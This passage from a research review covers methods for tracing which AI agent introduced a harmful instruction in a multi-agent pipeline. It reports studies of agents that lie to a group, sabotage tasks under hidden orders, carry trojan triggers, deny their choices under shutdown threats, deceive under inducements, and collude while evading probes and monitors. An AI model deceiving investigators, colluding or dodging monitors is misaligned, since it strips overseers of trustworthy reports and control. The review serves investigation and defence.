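In the TradingAgents sessions, the data feed for company accounts includes results from quarters that have not yet happened on the simulated date. This is harmless and unrelated to the injected faults, but most agents noticed it and mentioned it in their reports. When the agents voted alone, each named the fault it judged most serious, which was usually the injected one. Before a shared vote, however, they read a summary that listed every agent's suspects, followed by the components that more than one agent had flagged. The fundamentals analyst, which uses the company accounts feed, stood out in that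 summary.

For four of the six faults, the group using DeepSeek then blamed the fundamentals analyst in at least 16 of the 17 trials. With GPT-OSS 120B, the group tended to blame the market analyst instead. Votes were now unanimous in 55% of cases with DeepSeek and 43% with GPT-OSS 120B, whereas neither model had produced a unanimous vote when agents voted independently.

The agents kept their original suspect and added the popular one. After agents using GPT-OSS 120B read the reports, 48% of the votes gained the true culprit, but 82% gained an innocent component. Most agents added the same innocent component, so it received at least as much support as the culprit. About half of the TradingAgents verdicts with this model changed from right to wrong, and none changed from wrong to right. A summary of honest reports was enough to align the votes, so the error floor from a shared script arose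 without any collusion.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the agents had also stopped looking for the component that caused the failure and begun looking for anything abnormal in the session. The researchers propose three remedies, which they have not tested: telling agents to name a single root cause or abstain, removing the list of components that several agents flagged, and reducing the weight of an agent's vote in proportion to the number of components the agent accuses.

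Interrogation ended the agents' unanimity in eight of the nine rows but did not restore independent judgement. Agents named more suspects afterward. On TradingAgents this happened to help two of the models, because the extra accusations no longer fell on the same analyst. On RehabTeam, which has no such obvious false suspect, sharing the reports did little harm, but the interrogation itself lowered scores by 13 to 16 points with every model.

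It also used more tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) than any other phase. For one TradingAgents case with DeepSeek, the outside evaluator used about 40,000 tokens, independent reports and votes used 583,000, and the full protocol used 3.3 million. Each question to a peer resent that peer's whole session context. Across the BLAME tests, independent voting used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the evaluator. The full protocol used about ten times as many as the evaluator on RehabTeam and 78 to 111 times as many on TradingAgents.

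### Did the faulty agents have anything to hide?

The injected faults are plausible, and some involve concealment. For example, the faulty risk manager overrides the other analysts' advice without mentioning it. But the fault descriptions do not instruct faulty agents to mislead the audit afterwards. The prompts encourage agents to confess by telling them that the safety of the system matters most and that helping may mean admitting their own mistakes, and agents face no penalty for confessing. Most false reports in these trials are therefore likely to be honest mistakes. The published tables pool the votes of faulty and non-faulty agents, so they do not show how often a faulty agent accused itself.

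One fault comes closer to concealment. The Bull Researcher is supposed to argue for buying a share, but in this fault it only claims to do so while undermining the case throughout. Independent voting identified the fault in only 6 of 51 runs across the three models, and the full protocol in 3. The same method found the invented scandal in 47 of 51 runs. Covert sabotage may well be harder to find than an open error, but one fault is too little evidence to settle the question.

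The formula for adding up votes gives extra weight to self-accusation. If *N* is the number of components and *d* is the number of places where an agent's vote differs from a vote against itself alone, the weight is

0.25 + ½ × (1 − *d*/*N*)

In TradingAgents, which has fifteen components, an agent that accuses only itself has *d* = 0 and a weight of 0.75. An agent that accuses only one other component has *d* = 2, because its vote omits itself and includes the other component. Its weight is 0.683. A confession therefore counts about 10% more than an accusation in TradingAgents, and about 24% more in RehabTeam, which has seven components.

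Giving confessions extra weight assumes that an agent knows its own conduct best and reports it truthfully. Lying breaks the second assumption. A guilty agent can accuse a neighbour instead of confessing, and its vote still counts at almost full weight. A colluder can confess falsely to protect the introducer, and that vote receives the extra weight. The parent, the sensors and the data feeds have no vote, so a fault that starts with one of them can never receive the extra weight. In practice, the extra weight was too small to matter. When the team counted all votes equally, no verdict changed in any testbed, model or condition.

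### One liar who holds key evidence

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) included a deliberate liar in a group of five AI agents. They adapted 120 short stories in which people move an object from place to place. Each agent plays one character and knows only what that character saw. No agent saw everything, but their combined observations, if reported honestly, are enough to determine where the object ended up. The group has to find that location and is not asked to identify the liar. The set-up still resembles a disputed handoff, because exactly two agents know the final location first-hand and one of them may give a false account.

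In one story, a turnip moves from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, then back to the pantry. Hannah saw the last two moves and Lucas saw the last one. In the deceptive version, Hannah falsely reports another move, back to the bottle. A third of the stories use an invented move like this. In another third, the liar claims to have watched for longer than it did, so that an old location looks current. In the rest, it claims that a genuine but outdated message arrived after the final move.

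Each agent voted privately five times: once based on its own observations, once after reading the others' testimony, and once after each of three rounds of public discussion. It could also answer that the location was unknown. Every story had two versions, one with an honest key witness and one with a deceptive one, and each version was run with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, using the same model in all five roles. There were 360 honest runs and 360 deceptive runs. A verdict required agreement from three of the four agents other than the key witness.

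The group agreed on the true location in 72.5% of runs when every agent was honest, and in 14.2% when one lied. In about half of the failed runs with a liar, the group agreed on the liar's location. The rest ended without a verdict. Grok-4.5 did best of the three models when every agent was honest and worst when one lied, so skill at combining evidence did not protect the group.

When the agents voted again after reading the testimony, but before any discussion, the gap between honest and deceptive runs had already reached about 85% of its final size. Discussion then moved each group further in the same direction. In the deceptive runs, it mostly turned uncertainty into agreement on the false location. The three agents who had not seen the object's final location discussed the honest witness's testimony about as often as the liar's, but 70.7% of their statements supported the liar's version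 and 25.4% supported the honest one.

Gullibility may be only part of the explanation, because a lie can be consistent with the honest evidence. In the turnip story, Lucas saw the third move and nothing later, so his truthful account does not contradict Hannah's claim of a fourth. A careful listener would have no firm ground for rejecting her lie, which fits the honest evidence much as A5's did on the chain of sixteen agents. Invented moves were indeed the most damaging of the three kinds of deception. But "unknown" would often have been a better answer than the liar's location, and many groups did not choose it.

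### False evidence after the liar has left

In a second experiment with GPT-5.5, the key witness gave its testimony and then took no part in the discussion or the final vote. The other four agents found the true location in 93 of the 120 stories when the witness said nothing useful, but in only 37 when it gave false testimony. The results were similar when a lying witness stayed to argue.

Honest agents kept repeating the lie after the liar left. In the last round of discussion, 273 honest agents still cited the liar's testimony, and 197 accepted the location it gave. They had no particular reason to doubt the source, and each repetition could look like another piece of evidence. Keeping the liar in the discussion mainly spread its testimony to more agents, including some that had until then relied only on the honest witness.

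Suspending a suspect agent does not remove the answers that other agents have already read, so several witnesses who name the same culprit may all be repeating one agent. The first result also suggests that ignoring a doubtful witness can do little harm when another witness saw the same event, because leaving out the key testimony did far less harm than including a false version.

Yan and colleagues then added three observers who had seen nothing of the story. Some only read the finished discussion and voted. A majority of these observers chose the true location in 32 runs and the liar's location in 18, compared with 31 and 51 runs for the participants. Having no first-hand evidence made the observers more cautious but no better at finding the truth. The effect was stronger when observers joined the discussion. Across the whole group, agreement on the liar's location fell by 90%, but agreement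 on the true location also fell, and more runs ended in uncertainty. This trade-off is useful if a false accusation does more harm than an unresolved case.

Agents in POIROT did best when they voted alone, but when agents in the turnip story voted on their own observations, more than three quarters of the votes were "unknown" and about 7% were correct. The results differ because many agents in POIROT's trading firm had enough of the log to identify the culprit by themselves, whereas no character in the turnip story knew the whole route. When evidence is scattered like this, someone has to combine it. Collecting each agent's first-hand observations in private and combining them outside the group would be a sensible compromise, but neither team tested that.

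### Interrogating agents that hide their aims

In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a system to question agents that had been secretly instructed to sabotage a task. They wrote four kinds of hidden instruction: promote a workable but inferior solution, steer the group towards a different problem, present invented facts as common knowledge, or waste time with exhaustive analysis. All four also require the agent to look cooperative, or at least rigorous.

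Their system, AgentXposed, works from what agents say and from public information about their roles, without access to their hidden prompts.

1. A language model scores each agent from 1 to 10 on six personality traits, one of which is honesty and humility. The traits come from HEXACO, a model used in personality psychology.
2. It updates the scores as the discussion goes on. If an agent's scores shift by more than one point on average, the questioning begins.
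3. A questioner modelled on the Reid technique, a method of police interrogation, challenges inconsistencies and confronts the agent with possible evidence of deception. It also plays down the seriousness of deceiving others, to encourage an admission. Each question takes account of the previous answers.
4. The model rescores the agent after each reply, and the size of the shift decides the verdict.

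In one case, a group of agents discussed an exam question whose correct answer was the Battle of Badr. One agent kept arguing for the Battle of Uhud and cited historians selectively. Its trait scores fell, and the questioner asked why it disagreed with the accepted answer. The agent sounded conciliatory but never addressed the counter-evidence, and the system flagged it.

The team tested detection on discussions between GPT-4o-mini agents about multiple-choice exam questions. The ranges below cover groups led by a coordinator, groups of equals, and groups arranged in layers.

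| Hidden instruction | Malicious agents caught | Accusations that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Promote an inferior solution | 73.8% to 77.5% | 81.1% to 83.8% |
| Change the problem | 66.3% to 70.0% | 77.5% to 78.9% |
| Present invented facts | 66.3% to 67.5% | 76.8% to 79.4% |
| Waste time | 56.3% to 63.8% | 75.0% to 78.5% |

Between a sixth and a quarter of the accusations therefore fell on innocent agents. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 80 malicious agents in each test. If that was the sample size, the best result was 62 caught with 12 false accusations, and one of the worst was 48 caught with 16. Xie and colleagues do not say how many innocent agents took part, so it is unclear how likely an innocent agent was to be accused. If sabotage were rarer than in these tests, a larger share of the accusations would be false.

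Concealment clearly helped the saboteurs. Under a coordinator, the system caught up to 95% of agents that made no effort to disguise themselves.

The contribution of the questioning is less clear because the experiments do not include a version without interrogation. They do replace HEXACO with two other personality models, which do worse, but the trait scores alone might have caught most of the same agents. The questioner's prompt also includes an instruction to explore an agent's disagreement with the consensus. This is reasonable when the group is right, but in the deceptive turnip story the agent that disagrees may be Lucas, the honest witness.

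A wrong verdict can also do practical harm. Removing the flagged agent raised accuracy by about ten points in several settings but lowered it on programming tasks, perhaps because the group had lost a member. Reminding the agent of its role and goals, instead of removing it, raised programming accuracy by two to four points.

### Provoking a hidden trigger

The three experiments described so far rely on what agents say about a session. In *The Adaptive Interrogator*, Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead try to make a malicious agent misbehave during questioning. They focus on agents that organisations rent from outside suppliers and can reach only by sending messages. Such an agent may contain a trojan, in which case it behaves normally until a certain word, sentence pattern, meaning or sequence of turns triggers the trojan.

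A "judge" agent converses with the suspects and improves its questions with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the more successful attempts and varies them to produce the next batch. The idea comes partly from party games in which players must find a secret traitor. The team tested the judge on agents built from Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. They report negligible false positives on systems without a trojan and detection rates of up to 100% in specific configurations, but the published summary doesn't include an average rate or the number of questions.

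Probing an agent for hidden triggers avoids one weakness of testimony, since an agent cannot easily deny something it has just done. Each probe also produces new evidence, as sending new traffic does in the search for a node that drops packets. But probing shows only what an agent can do, which doesn't establish what it did in a particular session. An agent with a trojan might have played no part in the incident, and an agent that introduced the harmful instruction by copying it from a poisoned web page may have no hidden trigger to find.

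### How many questions the experiments used

| Experiment | Who answers | Does the guilty agent lie on purpose? | Questions used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, independent votes | Every agent in the system | It has no instruction to mislead the audit | One report and one vote per agent | Exact culprits in 30.7% to 85.3% of trials |
| The same, full interrogation | Every agent, also questioned by its peers | As above | At most eight model calls per agent, no count of questions | Exact culprits in 18.7% to 66.7% of trials |
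| Yan and colleagues | Five agents with partial evidence | Yes, one agent in the deceptive runs | Five votes and three rounds of discussion | True location agreed in 72.5% of honest runs and 14.2% of deceptive ones |
| Xie and colleagues | Agents under suspicion | Yes, it has orders to hide its aim | Several rounds, no count | 56.3% to 77.5% of malicious agents caught |
| Khan and colleagues | Agents from outside suppliers | It behaves normally until triggered | Evolving probes, no count in the summary | Up to 100% detected in some configurations |

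The percentages in the last column cannot be used to rank the methods because they come from different tasks: finding one faulty component among fifteen, agreeing on the location of a turnip, and spotting a saboteur in a discussion.

The reported results also lack a query budget in the theory's sense, which would show how accuracy changes as the investigator asks more questions. POIROT comes closest. Its independent version uses a known number of model calls, 24 for the twelve trading agents, and the team measured the tokens used in each condition. The interrogation is capped at eight calls, but an agent can vote before reaching the cap. Yan and colleagues fix the number of votes and rounds in advance and do not vary it in the main experiment. Xie and colleagues do not report how many questions were asked, although the resources needed to catch a saboteur depend on that number.

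The POIROT experiment also never asked an agent the same question several times to compare its answers. It ran its models at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from their output, so repetition would probably have added little. Its accuracy figures therefore cannot be used as *p*, the chance that each fresh answer is true, in the formulas for random lies.

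## Whether AI agents' false answers fit the assumptions

The formulas for random lies assume that *p*, the chance of a true answer, is fixed and above one half, that repeating a question produces an answer independent of earlier ones, and that witnesses err independently of each other. The guarantees against colluders instead assume a limit on the number of liars. Published measurements bear on each of these assumptions, but most come from tests of models' honesty or checks of AI graders, so they apply only roughly to an investigation.

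### A lying rate that moves with the stakes

*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) used a game of twenty questions to catch false denials. The model picks one object from a short list, such as four fruits, and records its choice in a separate field of every reply. After a few general questions, the researchers copy the conversation once for each object and ask in each copy whether that object is the chosen one. An honest model answers yes in exactly one copy, so a model that answers no in all of them has denied its own choice.

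The team varied only the stakes. One version of the rules mentions no penalty, another says the model loses if it confirms the right object, and the last threatens a losing model with immediate shutdown. Each model played 300 games under each version.

| Model | No penalty | Confirming means losing | Losing means shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.3% | 26.7% |
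| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0.3% | 42.0% |

How often Qwen denied its choice also depended on the game's subject. Under the shutdown threat, it did so in 17% of the games about vehicles and 67% of those about animals.

A guessing game rewards bluffing, so these rates may not hold in an interrogation. But all three versions used the same questions, and a small addition to the rules raised Qwen's denial rate from 0% to 42%.

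A change of this size makes a question budget based on a constant *p* far too small. On the chain of sixteen agents, asking each of the four halving questions 29 times finds the introducer 95% of the time if *p* is 0.7. If the stakes lower every witness's *p* to 0.58, the value that Qwen's 42% would imply, the same 116 questions succeed only about 43% of the time. The number of questions a noisy binary search needs rises from roughly 34 to 216. Even if A5, the introducer, is the only agent that lies at this rate, there is about a 19% chance that most of its 29 answers are false, in which case the search blames A4. An investigator who had measured *p* in calm conditions would have done worse still, because they would have seen no lies and asked each question only once.

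*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents report about their own work, which is closer to testimony, using nine newer models. In one example, an agent claims to have downloaded a file after a tool returns a message that the file does not exist. The benchmark has 1,532 pairs of tasks from 28 professional settings, such as clinical trials and financial compliance. Both tasks in a pair give the agent the same facts, but one is neutral and the other adds an inducement: a threatened penalty, a reward, weak checking or conflicting demands. The table gives the percentage of runs that a judge model classed as deceptive, first without and then with the inducement.

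| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2 → 36.8 | 1.6 → 31.7 | 1.5 → 47.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.5 → 45.5 | 11.1 → 27.3 | 5.5 → 84.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3 → 36.0 | 20.4 → 64.4 | 58.3 → 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.1 → 36.2 | 22.2 → 68.1 | 53.1 → 78.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1 → 66.6 | 13.2 → 28.0 | 54.7 → 97.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0 → 54.8 | 4.9 → 40.1 | 3.1 → 99.6 |
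| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9 → 27.1 | 2.2 → 10.7 | 33.1 → 94.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8 → 80.6 | 4.3 → 21.9 | 21.7 → 99.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19.1 → 78.4 | 7.2 → 43.5 | 50.5 → 98.5 |

The rate rose in all 27 comparisons, by an average of about 42 points. A low rate under neutral conditions did little to predict the rate under an inducement. In the long tasks, for example, Grok 4.5 had the second-lowest rate without an inducement but the highest with one.

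These figures count runs that contain some deception, not single false answers, so an investigator can't subtract them from 100% to get *p*. They do suggest that false reports can outnumber true ones, which the random-lies model rules out. When they do, repeating the question makes the majority answer more likely to be false. If an agent answers falsely 80% of the time, the majority of nine independent answers is false 98% of the time. An investigator who knew this could reverse the verdict, but the rates in the table run from 1.5% to 99.6%, and it would be hard to know in advance whether a given agent answers falsely more than half the time.

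Deception can also become less frequent as inducements accumulate. In tool-use tasks with a reward, Xu and colleagues added further inducements one at a time for Claude Opus 5. Deception fell from 58.7% of runs with one inducement to 19.3% with four, while open refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The theory of yes-or-no questions does not cover witnesses that decline to answer. When the team tested inducements separately on tool use, rewards produced the most deception in eight of the nine models.

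An investigator's wording can give an agent more to gain or lose from its answer. A warning that the guilty agent will be shut down resembles the threat in the guessing game, and an offer of leniency is a reward. Neither experiment tested an interrogation, but both give a reason to keep threats and promises out of the questions.

The judge model's classifications matched the combined verdict of human reviewers in 97 of 100 sampled cases, and most of the disagreements were about subtle concealment. The tasks are synthetic and some of the inducements are strong, so the rates are probably better evidence of how far a model's honesty can shift than of how often agents lie at work.

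### When asking again gives a different answer

Qwen's 42% is an average over many different games. The team ran these games at temperature zero, like the POIROT trials. The figure doesn't show that Qwen would answer differently if asked the same question again at the same point in the same game. Qwen may always deny its choice in some games and never in others, in which case all 29 repetitions of a question would give the same answer.

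However, answers can change even at temperature zero if the conversation continues between them. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose one of ten numbers or one of ten objects and answer yes-or-no questions about it. Here the model did not write its choice down. After every turn, the researchers asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation which item it had chosen, so that the check could not influence the game.

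GPT-4o changed the number it named in 43% of turns and the object it named in 23%. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed each in 38% of turns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its number at every turn but its object in only 12% of turns. Nearly every game contained at least one change. Yet GPT-4o's visible answers contained no contradictions in either game, so an opponent who saw only those answers would have had no sign of the changes.

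According to Luo and colleagues, the choice stays the same if the conversation states it. This suggests that the models produced a plausible choice each time someone asked, rather than storing one and then lying about it or forgetting it. In *Lying to Win*, by contrast, the choice was in the text throughout, and none of the three models denied it when there was no penalty, so a missing record is unlikely to explain the denials under threat.

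Asking an agent the same question repeatedly helps only if the agent still has the message it received. It may occasionally misread the message, but a majority vote over its answers can filter out those errors. An agent that no longer has the message gives answers that merely sound likely, so repeating the question only identifies its most common guess, however many times the investigator asks.

For example, suppose A5 has lost the message from A4, and the investigator asks ten times whether the instruction had already arrived. A5 says yes seven times, because harmful instructions usually come from somewhere else. With *p* = 0.7, the rule for random lies gives odds of about 30 to 1 that the instruction had arrived. But A5 would also have said yes seven times if it had introduced the instruction itself, so the ten answers carry no information and the investigator's original odds are still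 correct.

A model can give steadier answers without giving better ones. Luo and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to keep reporting the same choice, which cut how often it switched in the number game from 37% of turns to 14%. Its visible answers still contained a contradiction in every game. An investigator therefore learns more from finding out what an agent still has in its context than from checking how consistently it answers.

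### How often models make the same mistake

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. If the models' errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would predict fewer than one such pair.

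The correlation between two models' errors is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Its average over all pairs of models was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent witnesses that would provide the same amount of evidence. For *k* witnesses with an average correlation of ρ, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

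Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number of independent models can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Even when all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Differences in difficulty between sentence pairs, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained only 7% of the shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% with a finer measure. The average correlation was only slightly lower between models from different developers (0.39) than between models from the same developer (0.44), and the three most closely correlated pairs of models each came from two different developers. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step, the correlation rose to 0.46.

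Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same quantity for models choosing the better of two responses. They included newer models and copies of one model that were trained identically except for the random seed. The last column below applies the formula to a hypothetical panel of nine with the measured correlation.

| Models compared | Correlation between errors | What a panel of nine would be worth |
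|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.4 independent witnesses |
| Two copies of one model with different training seeds | 0.36 to 0.39 | 2.2 to 2.3 |
| The nine models tested by Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.6 |

The three models in the last row were the most accurate, each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Errors were less correlated between models of very different ability than between models of different brands. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that even two different kinds of AI judge share mistakes, with language models repeating nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model.

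Hossain and colleagues warn that the number of effective witnesses does not predict how often a majority will be right, because different patterns of error can produce the same average correlation. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a shared script, that nine witnesses follow one false script 20% of the time and are otherwise right 70% of the time. Their errors have a correlation of 0.32, close to what Kohli measured, but all nine would be wrong together in a fifth of cases, compared with a twentieth for Kohli's nine models. An investigator therefore needs to know both the correlation and how often all the witnesses are wrong together.

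On a chain, the problem is worst at a handoff, which has only two witnesses. The earlier odds of 49 to 9, or 5.4 to 1, for matching answers at *p* = 0.7 assumed that the two err independently. With a correlation of 0.39, the chance that both are right and the chance that both are wrong each rise by 0.39 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.08, so the odds become 0.57 to 0.17. The second witness therefore raises the odds from 2.3 to 1 to only about 3.3 to 1, instead of 5.4 to 1.

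The measured correlations come from models that graded the same text, so they apply most directly when an investigator asks several agents for an opinion on shared material, such as which component caused a failure. Agents reporting on messages they saw in different parts of a session may well err more independently. The models also answered separately, whereas in POIROT, reading one another's reports was enough to lead most of the agents to the same wrong culprit.

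### Counting the liars

An investigator might hope to use a collusion detector to find the maximum number of liars. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) detected collusion with probes, small classifiers trained to read the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding case ranks above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In a card game where collusion is very hard to see in the transcript, the best method for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00.

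That score is meant to detect whether any group of agents is colluding, but the investigator needs to know which agent introduced the harmful instruction. Rose and colleagues treat identifying the colluders as a separate problem, and one of their measures assumes exactly two colluders among four agents. All the colluders in their training data had been instructed to collude. The probes worked only partly when the team applied them to other researchers' experiments, in which collusion had emerged without an instruction.

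Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, examined what explains the high scores. They simulated committees of three to eight agents, in which the number of colluders ranged from one to all but one. Unlike earlier tests, theirs included agents that received the same instruction to collude but refused. A probe built using the published method could not tell refusers from colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46. A reconstruction of another published detector flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. Both detectors were mostly identifying agents that had received the instruction, whether or not they followed it.

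Adding refusers to the training data seemed to fix this and raised the AUROC to 1.00. But when the researchers removed the instruction from the text the probe's model processed, the AUROC fell to 0.61. The retrained probe had probably learned to detect the sentence in the refusers' prompts that told them they had decided to decline.

Two other flaws can inflate a detector's score:

- Scoring after the vote reveals the outcome. A rule that flags any committee in which someone voted for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.99 and needs no model at all. Before the vote, it finds nothing.
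- Comparing probes with monitors that read the conversation is unfair when the conversation contains no evidence. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote.

Mohsin and Rahman scored attempts to name the whole group of colluders by dividing the number of names on both the suspect list and the true list by the number on either. Their best method scored 1.00 before the vote without being given the number of colluders. But it used scores from the probe that mainly detects the instruction, so on this benchmark it was largely listing the agents that had received one. A classifier that read only the agents' messages scored 0.56, and the best language-model judge scored 0.29, roughly the score for two correct names when the two lists together contain seven different names.

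Counting every agent that received the malicious instruction would overstate the number of colluders. When the prompt let agents decide whether to join the scheme, 1,802 joined and 560 (24%) refused. If an investigator finds the same instruction in five agents' prompts, one of those agents may well have refused to follow it.

The researchers also trained a probe only on these free choices, so that it could not identify colluders by detecting the instruction. It separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instruction was gone, which suggests that some trace of the decision itself is detectable. The probe is a weak alarm, however. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest committees, the best version catches 45% of collusion attempts. If one committee in a hundred were colluding, more than two thirds of its alarms would be false.

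Probes may be more useful where no prompt contains the evidence. Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights and found that the instruction-reading probe identified those agents with an AUROC of 0.995. But at its original alarm setting, it also flagged 21% to 28% of the runs without the implanted goal. In a separate test, warning the agents about a monitor reduced the share of attempts caught from 87% to 71%, and the share fell to 55% when the colluders also had orders to evade the monitor.

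All of these probes need access to a model's internals, which organisations that rent agents through an outside service lack. Even with access, a detector can only estimate the number of liars, while the guarantees require a maximum. It is safer to work out the verdict for several possible numbers of liars and report where it changes. On the chain, each extra possible liar adds two places to how far apart suspects must be for arrival questions to be sure to separate them.

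### The assumptions and the evidence

| Assumption | Evidence | Consequence for the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| The lying rate is fixed | Marioriyad and colleagues found no false denials by Qwen without a penalty and 42% under a shutdown threat | Calculate the budget for several values of *p*, and leave threats and rewards out of the questions |
| True answers outnumber false ones | In long tasks with an inducement, Xu and colleagues found deception in more than 78% of runs for eight of nine models | A clear majority of repeated answers may be false |
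| Repeating a question gives fresh evidence | Without a written record, the models tested by Luo and colleagues changed their reported choice in 11% to 100% of turns | Check that the witness still has the message, and count identical repeats once |
| Witnesses err independently | Kohli and Hossain and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.21 to 0.56 | Treat nine agreeing models as about two to three witnesses |
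| The number of liars has a known limit | Mohsin and Rahman found that detectors barely separate agents that colluded from agents that refused | Give the verdict for each plausible number of liars, and do not count instructed agents as colluders |

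## Experiments that read or replay the record

If a pipeline has kept its messages, an investigator can use that record to look for the agent that introduced the harmful instruction, without relying on agents to answer questions truthfully. The investigator can read the log, or replay part of the pipeline with a message removed or changed to see whether the harm disappears.

### Reading the log

Log reading is usually tested on Who&When, which supplied 121 of POIROT's cases. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gathered 184 logs from 127 systems that had failed to answer real-world questions. Three experts marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

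The experts were looking for the decisive error. An agent's mistaken action at step *t* qualifies if replacing it with a correct one would have made the failed run succeed, with everything before *t* unchanged and everything after it changing in response. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. In the chain of sixteen agents, a refusal by any agent from A6 to A16 would have stopped the harmful instruction, but correcting A5 would have stopped it sooner, so A5's error is the decisive one.

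The agent that made the decisive error is not always the one that introduced the instruction. For example, an agent told to copy web pages makes no mistake by copying a poisoned one. If two agents each brought in the same instruction, correcting either one alone does not prevent the failure, so the run has no decisive error. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles joint causes by choosing the correction that would reduce the failure most.

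The three experts reran nothing, so they had to judge what a correction would have achieved. The work took them 84 hours in total. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own cases, and the three settled these by discussion. The reference answers therefore contain some judgement too.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues had a language model look for the error in a log by reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the error. The best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. The third method is a binary search that relies only on the model's judgment. A log of 128 steps requires seven choices, and a model that is right 70% of the time on each choice gets all seven right only 8% of the time.

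*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the best step-level results as of late 2026. The table gives the paper's comparison, in percent, of methods that do not receive the correct answer to the original task. The 58 hand-built logs come from one carefully designed system, and the other 126 come from systems assembled by software.

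| Method | Right agent, hand-built | Right step, hand-built | Right agent, generated | Right step, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole log at once (2025) | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Halving the log (2025) | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| CHIEF (2026) | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA, by Liao and colleagues (2026) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

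EMFA starts where the failure becomes visible, traces back through the earlier outputs that contributed to it, and marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It separately checks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. A model then compares up to four candidates and judges whether repairing each would have prevented the failure. When Liao and colleagues removed the part that traces how errors spread, step-level accuracy on the hand-built logs fell to 1.7%.

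Finding the step that caused a failure is still difficult in long logs. Wang and colleagues note that earlier methods found the right step about 15% of the time in ten-step logs and almost never in logs of about a hundred steps. Their own method improves step accuracy by up to 8.27% over earlier ones, but it is given the correct answer to the task. Someone investigating a harmful instruction has part of this advantage because they already know that the final action was wrong.

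These figures probably understate what current models can do, because EMFA's best results used the 2024 model GPT-4o. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026), GPT-6 Astra read 2,520 conversations containing planted messages that together supported a forbidden action, and it identified exactly the planted messages in 2,516 of them. But the conversations had only 10 to 50 messages, and the planted facts were designed to fit together, which makes them easier to spot than an ordinary reasoning error.

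Who&When also treats every log as complete and accurate. If an agent lied to another agent, the log records the lie as a message, but the benchmark includes no forged or deleted entries.

### Right answers that the evidence does not support

A model can also name the right source without having the evidence to prove it. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested this on 64 cases from agents that handled a simulated bank account. In one case, an agent read a bill, paid the account number on it and recorded "in-3" as the basis for the payment. An investigator needs a table that links such labels to records to establish that "in-3" refers to the bill.

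The team gave two models the logs with and without this table. It asked them which earlier record the agent had cited, among those containing the account number or other value under investigation. In 28 cases without the table, there was not enough evidence to answer. One of the models, Sonnet, made an unsupported claim in 26 of these cases, and 22 of those claims matched the full record.

Those 22 answers would count as correct in an accuracy score. The model found every earlier record containing the relevant value in all 64 cases, so it was not misreading the logs, but it was guessing which record the agent had cited. The guess is easy when only one earlier record contains the account number, but if the number appears in both a genuine bill and a planted page, guessing could lead an investigator to the wrong one.

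Adding the table led both models to give more answers that the evidence supported. Investigators therefore need to keep the table along with the messages, and check that each cited record supports its finding. Even then, a citation written by an agent shows only what the agent claimed to rely on, which may not be what influenced it.

### When the log does not show the source

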